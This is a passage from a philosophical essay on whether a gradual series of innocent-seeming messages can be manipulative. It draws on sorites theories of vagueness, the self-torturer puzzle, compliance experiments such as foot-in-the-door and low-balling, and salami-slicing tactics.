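The comparison also has limits, because microaggressions tend to accumulate when many people share the same prejudices, whereas the eight messages came together by chance. *Microaggressions as Negligence* treats most microaggressions as a form of carelessness but makes an exception for "environmental" ones, which have no particular perpetrator and call for other remedies. The original scattered version is more like these than like carelessness, because no colleague missed anything a considerate person would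 have noticed. Tom was harmed, but it is doubtful that anyone, or even the group, manipulated him.

Suppose, finally, that Vera arranges all eight messages. She asks one colleague to check how Tom is sleeping, gives another the story about the burned-out manager to pass on, and so on, without telling any of them why. Tom receives the same messages from the same people, who are as innocent as before. But now Vera is steering him, and he seems to have been manipulated.

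Of all the versions, this comes closest to a manipulative whole with innocent parts. If the parts are the eight messages, each comes from someone who meant well and had no reason to suspect a plan. A defender of act-based accounts can reply that Vera's eight requests to her colleagues are also parts, and that she made them to mislead Tom. Greenspan says that when two police officers play good cop and bad cop, the suspect may have a complaint against both, because they share the tactic. Tom has no such complaint against the colleagues, because they didn't know about Vera's tactic.

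## When a series of messages first becomes manipulative

Tom could go through eight messages one at a time. Suppose instead that Vera sends him forty over ten weeks. She asks several times how he is sleeping, mentions the burned-out manager again, asks after his daughter, praises his present team, and finally asks whether he will withdraw. Each message makes the post look slightly less attractive. None is a lie, and she never mentions that she may apply herself. Someone may be sure that she hadn't manipulated Tom after one message and that she had by the end, yet be unable to say when that changed.

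### The argument from one more message

Vera can turn this difficulty into a defence:

1. After one message, the series is not manipulative.
2. If the series is not manipulative after n messages, it is not manipulative after n + 1.
3. So the series is not manipulative after forty messages, or after any other number.

If M(n) means "the series is manipulative after n messages", the argument's first premise is ¬M(1), and applying the rule "if ¬M(n), then ¬M(n + 1)" thirty-nine times gives ¬M(40). Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap. In the original version, one grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains don't make a heap either.

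According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), such an argument needs a series of cases in which neighbours differ only slightly, and a word that clearly applies at one end and clearly doesn't at the other. Vera's campaign qualifies only because none of its messages is outrageous. If message 23 were an invented rumour, premise 2 would be plainly false for n = 22. People who use salami-slicing, reaching a large result by steps too small to provoke an objection, create a suitable series on purpose.

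The argument also works in reverse. The series is manipulative after forty messages, and removing one message never makes a manipulative series innocent, so it was already manipulative when Vera had only asked how Tom was sleeping. Since the two arguments have the same form and contradict each other, at least one of them must be faulty. Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler accepted arguments of the first kind and concluded that words like "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing. Applied to "manipulative", that conclusion would mean that nobody, including Vera, has ever manipulated anyone.

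Someone who accepts the inheritance argument can reject premise 1. People use sorites arguments in a similar way when they warn of a slippery slope and conclude that nobody should take even the first step. Asgeirsson points out in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* that rejecting the first premise doesn't work as a general answer, since doing so in every such argument would again leave vague words applying to nothing. Planned Vera's intention is a separate reason to reject premise 1 in her case. But the puzzle returns for any Vera whose first message was sincere, so it is better to find out what is wrong with premise 2.

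### Where theories of vagueness put the line

Timothy Williamson thinks vague words have sharp boundaries, and that vagueness is our ignorance of where they lie. On this view, one message made the series manipulative. If it was message 17, premise 2 is false for n = 16 and true everywhere else. Williamson holds that the way people use a word determines its boundary, but nobody can survey all of that use or work out the boundary from it. A judge who called the series manipulative after exactly 17 messages would be right only by luck, because the series after 16 would have looked the same to her.

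This answer leaves ordinary logic intact, but even its supporters grant that it is hard to believe. Russ Shafer-Landau also objects that, when applied to moral words, it implies implausibly many moral truths that nobody could know. Vera would have crossed a line at message 17 with no way of knowing it was there. Still, she could know that three messages didn't cross the line and that thirty-five did, so her ignorance of the exact point wouldn't excuse the campaign.

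Kit Fine's answer, supervaluationism, is that usage leaves the boundary unsettled. There are many acceptable ways to make the word precise, and a statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose there are fourteen acceptable boundaries to check, one at each message from 12 to 25. A boundary at message 12 means that the series counts as manipulative from that message onwards.

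| Statement | Boundaries on which it is true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The series was manipulative after 11 messages | 0 of 14 | False |
| The series was manipulative after 18 messages | 7 of 14 | Neither true nor false |
| The series was manipulative after 25 messages | 14 of 14 | True |
| Message 17 was the first to make the series manipulative | 1 of 14 | Neither true nor false |
| Some message was the first to make the series manipulative | 14 of 14 | True |

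Premise 2 is false on this theory because every acceptable boundary makes one of its steps fail, though a different step each time. Of the thirty-nine steps, twenty-five hold on all the boundaries, and each of the other fourteen fails on exactly one. So it is true that some step fails, but we can't truly say of any particular step that it fails.

If Fine is right, "some message was the first to make the series manipulative" can be true even though "message 17 was the first" is not, nor is the same claim about any other message. Tom can then answer the most natural challenge to his complaint, which Vera may raise by arguing that no message was the first because he can't say which one was. Critics find it odd that an existence claim can be true without a true instance. They also ask why the acceptable boundaries should start at exactly message 12, since it seems just as unclear where the unclear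 region begins.

Other philosophers think truth itself comes in degrees. Suppose "the series is manipulative" is true to degree 0 after message 11 and gains 1/14 with each message from 12 to 25, when it reaches degree 1. After 18 messages it is half true. Under a common rule, if the first part of an "if … then" statement is truer than the second, the whole statement falls short of full truth by the difference. Each of the fourteen doubtful steps in premise 2 is then true to degree 13/14, or about 0.93. This explains well why Vera's argument is persuasive. Every step is almost completely true, but the fourteen small losses add up to 1, so the conclusion is completely false.

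The numbers are the weak point. It isn't clear what it means for a charge of manipulation to be 0.57 true, or why each message should add the same amount. Under the usual rules, after 18 messages it would also be half true that the series both is and is not manipulative, which many people would call simply false.

Diana Raffman's 1994 answer looks at how someone judges the series step by step. Imagine that Tom rereads the messages in order and asks himself after each one whether Vera had manipulated him yet. He says no up to message 19 and yes at message 20. Raffman hypothesizes that when he switches, he also changes his mind about some of the earlier messages, so that if he now went back to message 19, he would say yes there too. His standard has shifted, and he never applies a single standard that separates message 19 from message 20. Premise 2 seems true because we compare neighbouring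 messages in pairs and always treat the two messages in a pair alike.

Critics replied that this explains how people behave when going through such a series, but not what is wrong with the argument itself. Raffman later developed a different theory, in which a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places even in a single context. One colleague who reads the transcript might draw the line at message 14 and another at message 21, and neither would be mistaken. Each way of using the word stops somewhere, so premise 2 is false on each of them.

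A standard can also shift because the conversation itself changes. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) describes David, who wants to go out with Dina's friend. He tells Dina, truthfully, that useful people will be at a party, and hopes that she will bring the friend. Cohen sees no manipulation if Dina asked David whether to go. But Cohen thinks it was manipulation if David approached her, knowing that she was interested in him, even though the advice was equally good. Similarly, if Tom began asking for Vera's opinion at message 15, her next few answers might do less to make the series manipulative than if she had volunteered them. The acceptable boundaries would then move because the facts about the conversation had changed, even if nobody used the word "manipulative" differently.

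None of these theories identifies the message Vera asks for, but all reject her conclusion. Someone who has to decide a real complaint may therefore have to choose a cutoff that the facts don't provide. Timothy Endicott discusses a law under which the state must prosecute people "within a reasonable time". One more day can't make a reasonable delay unreasonable, yet courts must allow one prosecution and dismiss an almost identical one. Vera's firm could avoid such verdicts by fixing a limit, such as twenty messages. But as Endicott says of law, a precise rule can also be arbitrary if it doesn't fit the reasons for having it. This limit could prohibit twenty friendly messages while allowing nineteen ruthless ones.

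### Vagueness in number and vagueness in kind

We can be unsure how many messages make a series manipulative, and also what those messages must be like. A limit of twenty messages would settle only the first question. Ackerman's "combinatorial vagueness" is uncertainty of the second kind. "Heap", by contrast, is mostly vague about number, because we know that only the grains and their arrangement matter.

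Suppose four features that might count towards manipulation appear at different times. From message 6, Vera plays on Tom's worry about his family. From message 11, she writes more often than a colleague normally would. At message 19, Tom asks who else might apply, and she changes the subject. By message 30, he is leaning towards a decision that is bad for him. One judge might think the first two features are enough and date the manipulation to message 11. Another might require concealment and choose message 19, while a third might say Tom has not been manipulated until he has been harmed, and choose message 30. The judges disagree about which features manipulation requires, so if the only change between messages 11 and 18 was that there were more of them, the judge who requires concealment would have no reason to choose an earlier message.

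Cohen's example has only three steps, so vagueness about the number of steps hardly matters. Daphne wants Gabby to choose D, which would benefit Daphne, rather than A, and Gabby is indifferent between the two. Daphne recommends B and gives sensible reasons, and Gabby chooses it. Moving from B to C then seems reasonable, as does moving from C to D, and Daphne again argues honestly for each move. Cohen thinks Daphne manipulated Gabby, although Gabby reasoned well at every step and was content with D from the start. He uses the case against Noggle's view that manipulators lead people astray.

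It isn't obvious when this manipulation happened either. After the first step, Gabby had accepted good advice from someone with a hidden purpose. After the third, she had carried out a whole scheme without knowing it existed. One of Cohen's ten criteria for manipulation is whether the influencer makes the target a pawn in a grand plan. Gabby fits that description more fully with each step, so on his view the influence gradually becomes more manipulative without crossing a clear boundary. Cohen judges that none of the steps compromised Gabby's reasoning, but this doesn't show that none of them was manipulative. A defender of the context claim will say that Daphne's recommendation of B was manipulative because she had the whole scheme in mind when she made it.

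Vagueness in kind also allows a series to become less manipulative as it grows, whereas adding grains to a heap never stops it from being a heap. Vera might write in message 26, "I should have told you that I may apply too." That would end the concealment and let Tom reconsider everything she has said. If the series was manipulative after 25 messages, it may no longer be so after 30, especially if he still has time to decide. So knowing exactly when a series first became manipulative wouldn't tell us whether the finished series is manipulative.

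### When the aim was formed

A plan-based account seems to give a clearer date for when the manipulation began, because it depends on Vera's aim rather than the number of messages. If she saw the vacancy notice one evening after sending message 9 and decided to get Tom out, everything before that evening was innocent. People do sometimes make a decision at a particular moment, so an aim can have a sharper beginning than a series does.

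Aims can also form gradually. In the first week Vera might only have thought that things would be easier if Tom dropped out. By the third week she might have noticed that she was choosing her topics with this in mind, and by the fifth she might have wanted nothing else from the conversation. One more hour of wishing doesn't turn a wish into an aim, so the sorites argument applies again, with hours in place of messages. Kligman and Culver's test, whether the influencer's "primary" intent is still to convince in good faith, has the same problem. A motive can go from minor to primary with no exact moment of change, and Vera herself might not know when hers became primary.

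Even if we could date Vera's aim exactly, that wouldn't give us an exact date for the manipulation, because she must also carry out enough of her plan. A plan-based account can therefore leave two vague boundaries, one for having the aim and one for having acted on it enough. But unlike counting messages, it explains why forty messages from a sincere friend never become manipulative.

### Three dates for one campaign

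People who ask when the manipulation started may mean the first manipulative act, the beginning of the campaign, or the *completing move*, and these can all have different dates. The completing move is the one after which the series so far counts as manipulative, even if that move is not manipulative itself.

In the version where Vera decides after message 9 that she wants Tom out, she tells him the real deadline for withdrawing in message 10. This is the first step in her plan, but it is also information he needs. Her first manipulative act comes in message 12, when she retells the story of the burned-out manager to make him overestimate the danger. That act needn't make the whole series manipulative at once, just as one exaggeration doesn't make a long friendship manipulative. If the acceptable boundaries still run from 12 to 25, the message that makes the series manipulative is somewhere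 among those fourteen. Tom can still truthfully say afterwards that her campaign began with message 10.

Nobody who read message 10 on the day could have known that. The philosopher Arthur Danto discussed sentences of this sort in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). His best-known example is "The Thirty Years War began in 1618", which describes an event of 1618 by referring to something that ended thirty years later. Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who writes down everything as it happens, including people's thoughts, but doesn't know the future. Even this chronicler couldn't have written the sentence in 1618.

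Later events only make a new description of message 10 true, as they do with midway Vera's first four messages. If she had taken a job elsewhere the next morning, message 10 would not have begun a campaign of thirty-one messages, but her purpose in sending it would have been the same. Whether an act was manipulative depends on her purpose and the situation at the time, whereas whether it began a campaign depends partly on what came next. Tom can confuse these two questions in his anger. If he says it all started when she asked about his sleep, he is right that the conversation that led to him losing the post started there, but he would be wrong to infer that she was already manipulating him.

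| Version | First manipulative act | Completing move | Beginning, as told afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera forms her aim after message 9 | Message 12 | Somewhere from message 12 to 25 | Message 10 |
| The same Vera stops after message 10 | None | None | No campaign, at most a first step towards one |
| Vera has unsuspecting colleagues send the messages | One of her requests to them | Possibly a colleague's message | Her first request |
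| Forty colleagues write by chance | None | None, unless a coincidence can be manipulative | No campaign |

### A last step that is harmless in itself

It may seem that whatever completes a manipulative series must itself be manipulative. Computer science has a clear counterexample to the general idea. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, in *Defining Liveness* (1985), treat a property of a program as a set of permitted runs, where a run is the sequence of states that the program goes through. Some properties forbid a bad thing from ever happening, and these are called safety properties. Such a property P meets the following condition:

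If a run violates P, the run has a finite opening such that every continuation of that opening also violates P.

One of the openings that meet this condition must be the shortest, and its last step completes the violation. Suppose a program may read a confidential file and may send messages, but may not send anything after reading the file. A program that sends, reads and then sends again breaks this rule at its third step, even though that step is the same kind of action as the first, which was allowed. Order also matters, since sending twice and then reading would not have broken the rule.

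A similar rule for Vera's firm might forbid anyone with a hidden interest in a post from raising its drawbacks with a rival candidate more than ten times, directly or through others. Suppose Vera gets her colleagues to write to Tom, and the eleventh drawback comes from a man who knows nothing of her plan and is honestly answering a question about the hours. His message is the completing move, but he hasn't manipulated Tom, even when we judge the message in context. On definitions that require the influence to succeed, the completing move could even be Tom's reply that he will withdraw, although Tom isn't manipulating himself by sending it.

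So a message can, without contradiction, complete a manipulative series and not be manipulative itself. The example doesn't show that manipulation is non-compositional, because a critic can still object to Vera's requests. It also uses a precise rule, while the ordinary concept of manipulation is vague. On Fine's theory, we could apply the same reasoning to each acceptable boundary. Each would give a different shortest manipulative opening, ending with message 12 on one boundary and message 25 on another.

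Alpern and Schneider's condition is also stricter than the definition of a completing move, because it requires that no continuation could put things right. If Vera can put things right by telling Tom the truth in time, no opening meets this condition while he is still free to decide. Alpern and Schneider distinguish safety properties from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, such as an answer to every request. A duty to tell Tom at some point would be a liveness property, and no finite opening of an endless conversation could violate it, but here Vera must tell him before he decides. She could therefore be manipulating him for weeks before it is too late to undo the effect.

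### The self-torturer and the unwritten warning

Vera also has to decide when to stop, and she can't do it by looking for the message that makes the difference. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes someone in a similar position, who wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock. The device has settings from 0 to 1,000, and neighbouring settings feel the same. Each time she turns it up by one, she receives $10,000, and she can never turn it down. Every turn seems worth taking, since it brings money and no noticeable increase in pain. But at setting 1,000 she is in agony and would give back all $10 million to return to 0.

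Quinn's solution is for the self-torturer to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even if she would prefer one more turn when she gets there. Vera could similarly limit herself to five remarks about the drawbacks of the job. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't explain why a sixth remark would be wrong if five was only a convenient number.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that besides wanting money and less pain at each moment, the self-torturer has a vague project of living a life relatively free of pain. A project is vague in their sense if nothing fixes the exact point at which someone completes it. Their main example is writing a book. Skipping any one moment of work wouldn't prevent the author from finishing, but skipping too many would.

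They propose a principle called Non-Segmentation, which says that the self-torturer must stop before the last setting when she faces the whole series, but may take any single turn when she faces it in isolation. To support the second part, they imagine Barry, whose back already hurts as much as one of the higher settings would. Scientists offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. It seems reasonable for him to accept, although a self-torturer at the same level of pain might have good reason to stop. On this view, she has to stop somewhere in a fuzzy range, but she doesn't have to refuse any particular turn in it.

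Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe an amnesiac self-torturer. He forgets each earlier turn, thinks that an accident caused his pain, and doesn't expect another offer. He seems reasonable at every step, even if he ends up in agony. Tom is more like him than like the original self-torturer. Tom remembers Vera's messages, but he doesn't know that they form a series, and he thinks his growing doubts are his own. So he may not have been foolish to answer each message in good faith. Vera doesn't have the same excuse, because she can see the whole series.

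Tenenbaum and Raffman's point also holds when a single act can have a noticeable effect. They discuss a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent risk of causing cancer. Similarly, suppose each of Vera's messages has an independent 2% chance of tipping Tom into a bad decision. After forty messages, the chance that at least one has done so is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. No message is riskier than another, so if we judge each one only by its own risk, we must either allow all forty or forbid even the first. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is perfectly rational to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit, and it seems equally acceptable for a colleague to make a few discouraging remarks and then drop the subject.

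Several philosophers doubt that this calls for a new theory. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that the puzzle is an ordinary sorites. The early turns clearly bring more benefit than harm, the late ones clearly don't, and the point where this changes is vague. If he is right, some turns must be refused, though we can't say exactly which is the first. The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that most of our aims are graded, not vague. An author, for example, prefers a better book to a worse one rather than aiming for a vague standard of "good enough". On that view, we should compare what each message adds with how much it harms Tom, and some message will not be worth sending.

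Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that each further turn satisfies the self-torturer's preferences better than stopping would, but argues that on certain occasions she still ought not to take it. White (2017) thinks that both the plan-based solution and Tenenbaum and Raffman's are incomplete. But Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution fits better than its rivals do in one common kind of case, where people put off something they have to do at some point but not on any particular day. Dorothy Edgington calls this the "mañana paradox".

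In another version of the case, Vera means to tell Tom that she may apply for the job. She believes everything she writes to him and isn't trying to make the job look worse than it is. But she keeps putting off the admission because it is awkward and one more day never seems to matter. Tom could withdraw on any day without warning, and after ten weeks he does. She ought to have told him, yet on Tenenbaum and Raffman's view she didn't have to do it on any particular day. The forbidden-step argument doesn't apply to her either, because it depends on a last permissible step, and she couldn't have known which day would be her last chance.

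A single day's silence between colleagues is so ordinary that it is hard to call it wrong, though a critic can answer that each day carried a small risk for Tom and was therefore slightly wrong, so that the small wrongs added up. If no single day's silence was wrong, a person can act wrongly over ten weeks without acting wrongly on any one day. It is less clear that she manipulated him. She hid something that mattered to his decision and was careless about what he would make of her remarks, which may be enough on Klenk's account. On accounts that require an intention to mislead or to lead astray, she only failed to warn him.

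## Experiments on influence by small steps

The arguments about Vera have assumed that her earlier messages affect how Tom responds to the later ones. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions since the 1960s. They randomly assign people to receive either a series of requests or only the last one, then compare how many in each group agree to the last request.

### Three ways to prepare a request

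Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser introduced the best-known of these techniques, foot-in-the-door, in *Compliance without pressure* (1966). They named it after the salesman who uses his foot to stop a door from closing. A caller phoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked them eight questions about the soap they used. Three days later he rang again with a much larger request, to send five or six men to the woman's home for two hours to go through her cupboards and list the household products. Women in a second group had agreed to answer the questions, but he never asked the questions. A third group had only heard him describe his organisation, and he had not contacted a fourth before making the large request.

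Low-balling also starts by getting someone to agree, but the requester then makes the same request more demanding. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1978) phoned psychology students and asked them to take part in an experiment. They told one group straight away that it started at seven in the morning, and told the other group only after the students had agreed. Car dealers use the same method when they agree a price with a customer and then pretend to discover that the car must cost $500 more.

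The door-in-the-face technique starts with a request that the person refuses. In a 1975 study by Cialdini and colleagues, a requester asked one group of students at Arizona State University to work unpaid with young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. After they refused, the requester asked them to accompany a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. A second group heard about both tasks and could choose either, and a third heard only about the zoo trip.

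| Experiment | Before the last request, people had | Share who complied |
|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | Answered the soap questions | 53% |
| | Agreed to answer them | 33% |
| | Heard about the organisation | 28% |
| | Had no contact with the caller | 22% |
| Low-balling | Agreed before learning the starting time | 53% |
| | Made no commitment | 24% |
| Door-in-the-face | Refused the two-year job | 50% |
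| | Heard about both tasks together | 25% |
| | Heard nothing about the two-year job | 17% |

The low-ball figures count students who actually turned up at seven, which is a stricter test than saying yes on the phone.

### How well the effects have held up

*50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy*, the newest meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) of door-in-the-face, found a correlation of .14 between using the technique and getting people to say yes, across 89 comparisons. In 53 comparisons that measured what people actually did, the correlation was .08. If about half of the people asked agree overall, a correlation of .14 means that roughly 57% agree when the technique is used and 43% when it isn't. The correlation in the famous original zoo study comes to about .35, much larger than the average.

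*Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless reports a direct replication of the zoo study. The team approached 410 people at the University of Cologne and found almost the same pattern as the original, as Oliver Genschow explains in *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. This appears to be the only direct replication so far, at least according to FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in a public record of replications.

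*Preference for consistency as a moderator of the low-ball technique* (Maksim and Śpiewak, 2023) found that low-balling generally worked, and that it worked best on people who like to be consistent. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the low-ball compliance-gaining procedure* (Pascual, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,733 participants and found a correlation of .16. *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) pooled 19 comparisons, in which 53.7% of people complied after a low-ball and 32.6% without one. It included only studies from academic journals, which may be less likely to publish failures.

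The pooled evidence on foot-in-the-door is older. In a 1999 review, Jerry Burger argued that the technique triggers several psychological processes, some of which make people less willing to agree to the second request. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of .17 at best, and only for causes that benefit other people or society. They also found that door-in-the-face worked only when the second request came soon after the first, whereas a delay made no difference to foot-in-the-door. So there is some evidence that agreeing to a small request can still affect people days later, which is closer to Vera's fortnight than an effect that wears off in minutes.

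### What the comparison measures

In each experiment, both groups face the same final request, so its wording can't explain why one group agrees more often. Chance decides who is in which group, so differences between the people probably can't explain it either. That leaves what came before the final request. In the soap study, 53% of the women who had first answered questions about soap agreed, compared with 22% of those who hadn't, a difference of 31 percentage points. Nobody could have found this effect by studying only the request about the cupboards, because it was the same for both groups.

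If the first call put nobody off, out of every 100 women who received both calls, 22 would have agreed anyway and about 31 agreed because of the first call, but no one can say which women were in which group. So even if we knew that a series like Vera's usually works, we still couldn't tell whether it made Tom withdraw.

The order of requests can affect people's choices without anyone manipulating them. In Freedman and Fraser's second experiment, researchers asked residents to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their lawn. Of those who heard only this request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had been asked about two weeks earlier to display a small road-safety sign. Different people made the two requests, apparently for different organisations. If two real charities had made the same requests by coincidence, residents might have been just as willing to take the large sign, but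 no one would have been manipulating them. The eight colleagues' uncoordinated messages could therefore affect Tom even if they aren't manipulation.

The other two techniques seem to depend much more on having a single requester. Burger and Caputo describe two studies from 1981 in which low-balling worked less well, or not at all, when someone else announced the less favorable terms. In a 1975 experiment by Cialdini's team, fewer people agreed to a smaller request when a different person made it after a refusal than when it was the only request they heard.

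People may also have good reasons to answer differently after an earlier request, so a changed answer need not be a mistake or a sign of weakness. A woman who has spoken to a polite caller has learned something about him, and may sensibly trust him more when he rings again. Someone who refuses a large favour and is then asked for a small one may think the requester has met them halfway. Kyle Tusing and James Dillard found in 2000 that people tend to see this door-in-the-face situation as helping rather than bargaining, so the second explanation may apply less often than it seems.

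In two of the three techniques, a critic can find fault with a single move. Low-balling depends on a first request that leaves out a drawback the requester already knows about. In door-in-the-face, the requester expects people to refuse the first request and doesn't say so. The soap questions are more like Vera's messages, because they would be harmless if nothing followed. A defender of the context claim could still call them manipulative because of why the caller asked them. The experiments can't settle this, because they measure what people did, and both sides can accept those results.

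### Salami-slicing

Most of these experiments use only two requests, but someone who uses salami-slicing may take dozens of steps. The term is usually traced to Mátyás Rákosi, who led Hungary's Communists after the Second World War and described his party as removing its opponents one slice at a time. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed the tactic in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book about how states use threats. He gave the example of a child who is told not to go into the water and sits on the bank with his feet in it. When nobody objects, the child stands up, then starts to wade, and before long his parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

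Schelling was interested in how a country can wear down a rival's commitment through acts that are each too small to trigger the response the rival has threatened. A simple model shows how this can work on one person. Suppose Tom's position is a number that starts at 0, and he refuses any proposal more than 10 units from his current position. Vera proposes moves of 9 units at a time. He accepts each one and reaches 90 after ten steps, although he would have refused to go straight there.

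The model depends on what Tom compares each step with. If he always compares the new position with 0, he accepts the first step but refuses the second, which would take him to 18. Vera can't get him past 10, however small she makes the steps. His limit is 10 units in both cases, which differ only in whether his point of comparison moves.

A slow-moving point of comparison doesn't protect him as well as a fixed one. Suppose it moves a fraction *a* of the way towards his new position after each step. If Vera uses steps of *s* units, the difference he notices grows towards *s*/*a*, so he never objects if *s*/*a* is at most 10. With *a* = 1/2, he refuses her second step of 9, because it looks like a change of 13.5. But if she uses steps of 5, the changes look like 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on, always below 10, and ten steps take him to 50. With *a* = 1/10, she has to use steps of 1 unit and needs ninety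 of them to reach 90. A longer memory therefore means she needs more steps, but there is only a fixed limit on how far she can move him if his point of comparison doesn't move at all.

Schelling's parent, by contrast, remembers the original rule but doesn't think another few inches of water are worth a scene. Suppose each step leaves the target 9 units worse off, and refusing leaves her 10 units worse off. If a refusal prevents only that step, she does better to give in every time, and after ten steps she has lost 90. If the first refusal would end the whole series, she does better to refuse at once and lose only 10. Here the tactic works because the target doesn't expect more steps, or can't stop them all with one refusal. This describes Tom if he would find it awkward to tell Vera to stop talking about the job. Stopping one remark isn't worth the awkwardness, and he doesn't know that more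 are coming.

Schelling suggested that a country could make small steps less attractive by sometimes reacting when it didn't have to. In the model, if Tom had a 10% chance of objecting to each step and ending the conversation, all ten steps would succeed only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). But a person who reacted like this to friendly remarks would soon be hard to work with.

Salami-slicing can work even when the limit is precise, whereas the sorites argument about Vera's forty messages required a vague one. Suppose Vera's firm requires a manager's signature for any purchase above £1,000. An employee who wants £9,000 worth of furniture can buy ten items for £900 each without a signature. Everyone knows the exact limit, and no single purchase exceeds it. The firm could prevent this by applying the limit to the total, but not by making the rule more precise. When a limit is vague, salami-slicing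 has the additional advantage that the target can't say when he should have objected.

Some experimental evidence supports a limit on the size of a single step. Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989), whose results Burger and Caputo report, asked people to give $2 to the American Cancer Society. In three low-ball groups, they first asked for part of the money and then for the rest. Fifteen of 37 people gave the full $2 when the first request was for $1.50, seven of 37 when it was for $1, and four when it was for 50 cents. Among people asked for the full $2 at once, ten of 38 gave it.

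So a small increase did better than a large one, as the model predicts. The small increase also did better than an open request for $2, but that difference, 15 of 37 against 10 of 38, could easily be due to chance. Burger and Caputo found the same pattern when they pooled five comparisons in which the request grew by at least half. After these increases 27.6% complied, against 35.5% without a low-ball, though this difference could also be chance. They suggest that people may use the first request as an anchor for judging the second, which would be like Tom's point of comparison, or that a large increase may make people feel that someone is trying to trick them. No study had directly tested either explanation when they wrote. Wang and colleagues also raised the price only once, so their study doesn't show that people would accept a long series of small increases.

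### Influence by small steps that people welcome

If Tom looked back before withdrawing, he might remember that he had once given his health and family much less weight. But he could have changed his mind because he learned something. Someone who refused to move more than 10 units from where he started would be safe from salami-slicing, but he would also find it hard to learn from good reasons to move further.

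In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an uneducated boy to draw a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy first doubles the sides, which makes the area four times as large. He then tries sides of three feet, which give nine square feet instead of eight. Socrates keeps asking questions until the boy sees that he can use the first square's diagonal as the side of the new one. The boy might not have followed the answer if Socrates had given it at once. Schools do something similar when they teach arithmetic before algebra.

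In graded exposure, a treatment for phobias, a therapist might show a patient who fears spiders a photograph of one, then a spider in a jar, and later put one on her hand. The model fits this treatment well. The patient refuses anything much more frightening than what she has already managed, and each step changes what she compares the next one with. She gets better through this change, so a moving point of comparison can't be what is wrong with salami-slicing.

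Even Socratic questioning can resemble it. In Plato's *Republic*, Adeimantus complains that people who aren't used to Socrates's questions feel led a little astray by each one. Their small concessions add up to a large defeat, and they end up contradicting what they first said. He compares them to weak board game players gradually trapped by a stronger one. His complaint doesn't require any of Socrates's statements to be false or any of his questions to be unfair, and Tom could say much the same about Vera.

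### Steps that avoid an objection

A manipulator may make each step small so that the target won't object, but this doesn't distinguish him from the therapist. She shows a photograph first because her patient would refuse to touch a spider on the first day.

The therapist keeps the steps small so that the patient won't object to one of them, but the patient accepts where they lead, because she came to get rid of her fear. Tom would object to where Vera is taking him, so she keeps her messages small to stop him from considering the question until he is ready to give the answer she wants. So we should ask whether someone is keeping the steps small to avoid an objection to the whole. This criterion fits the meaning of salami-slicing and distinguishes Vera from the therapist and the teacher.

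The test doesn't cover every manipulative series. Someone using the door-in-the-face technique starts with the largest request. Adaptive Vera, who says whatever will work, would skip the small steps if one blunt remark were enough. The test also depends on why someone chose the size of the steps, which Tom can't learn from the messages.

### Showing the target the whole sequence

We could instead ask whether the target would have accepted the sequence if he had seen it in advance. Graded exposure passes this test easily, since therapists and patients often write the list of steps together. A pupil can't fully judge algebra before learning it, but can still agree to learn it in stages. If Vera had shown Tom her eight messages on the first day and explained that they were meant to make him withdraw so she could have the post, he would almost certainly have refused.

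This advance-disclosure test also shows why it is useful to compare each step with the start. Tom answers before the sequence has changed his view of the job. If Vera waited until message seven to ask whether he minded her approach, he might say he didn't, because by then he might already want to withdraw. We would learn less from that agreement than from his agreement on the first day.

Vera would have to disclose her aim as well as the texts, since a friend with no stake in the post could send the same eight messages. Adaptive Vera couldn't show him the texts because she doesn't know yet what she will write, so she would have to disclose her strategy instead. A therapist can easily do this by telling her patient, "We'll move on once the last step no longer frightens you."

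Whether the target would accept the sequence is also a separate question from whether it would still work once he knew about it. A person may be happy for friends to plan him a surprise party, although telling him would ruin it. *The Door in the Face Technique*, from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, warns that the technique may work less well if people detect it. That suggests the technique partly depends on people not noticing it, but it doesn't show whether they would mind. Someone who likes to haggle might be content to hear an inflated first request.

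Some people would reject honest influence if they saw it coming. Suppose Tom drinks too much and doesn't want to hear about it. A friend plans three frank conversations to tell him what she has seen, answer his questions and suggest that he see a doctor. He would refuse if she showed him the plan, but his wish to avoid the conversations doesn't make them manipulation. She may owe him some respect for that wish, but failing to show it would be a different fault from manipulating him.

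Manipulation can also pass the test. Cohen's Gabby was indifferent between A and D, so she might not have objected if Daphne had shown her the scheme for moving her from one to the other, yet Cohen counts the scheme as manipulation. A very submissive person might accept almost any proposed sequence.

So the test works better as a reason for suspicion than as a definition. If Tom would have refused, we should ask why. If he would have objected to Vera's hidden interest in the post, or to her making the drawbacks look larger than she thinks they are, his refusal points to something that the definitions of manipulation already count as a fault. If he would have refused merely because he dislikes talking about his health, it doesn't. The two tests also work well together, because a refusal that Vera expected, and kept her messages small to avoid, is better evidence against her than one she had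 no reason to expect.

### How ordinary people judge a series

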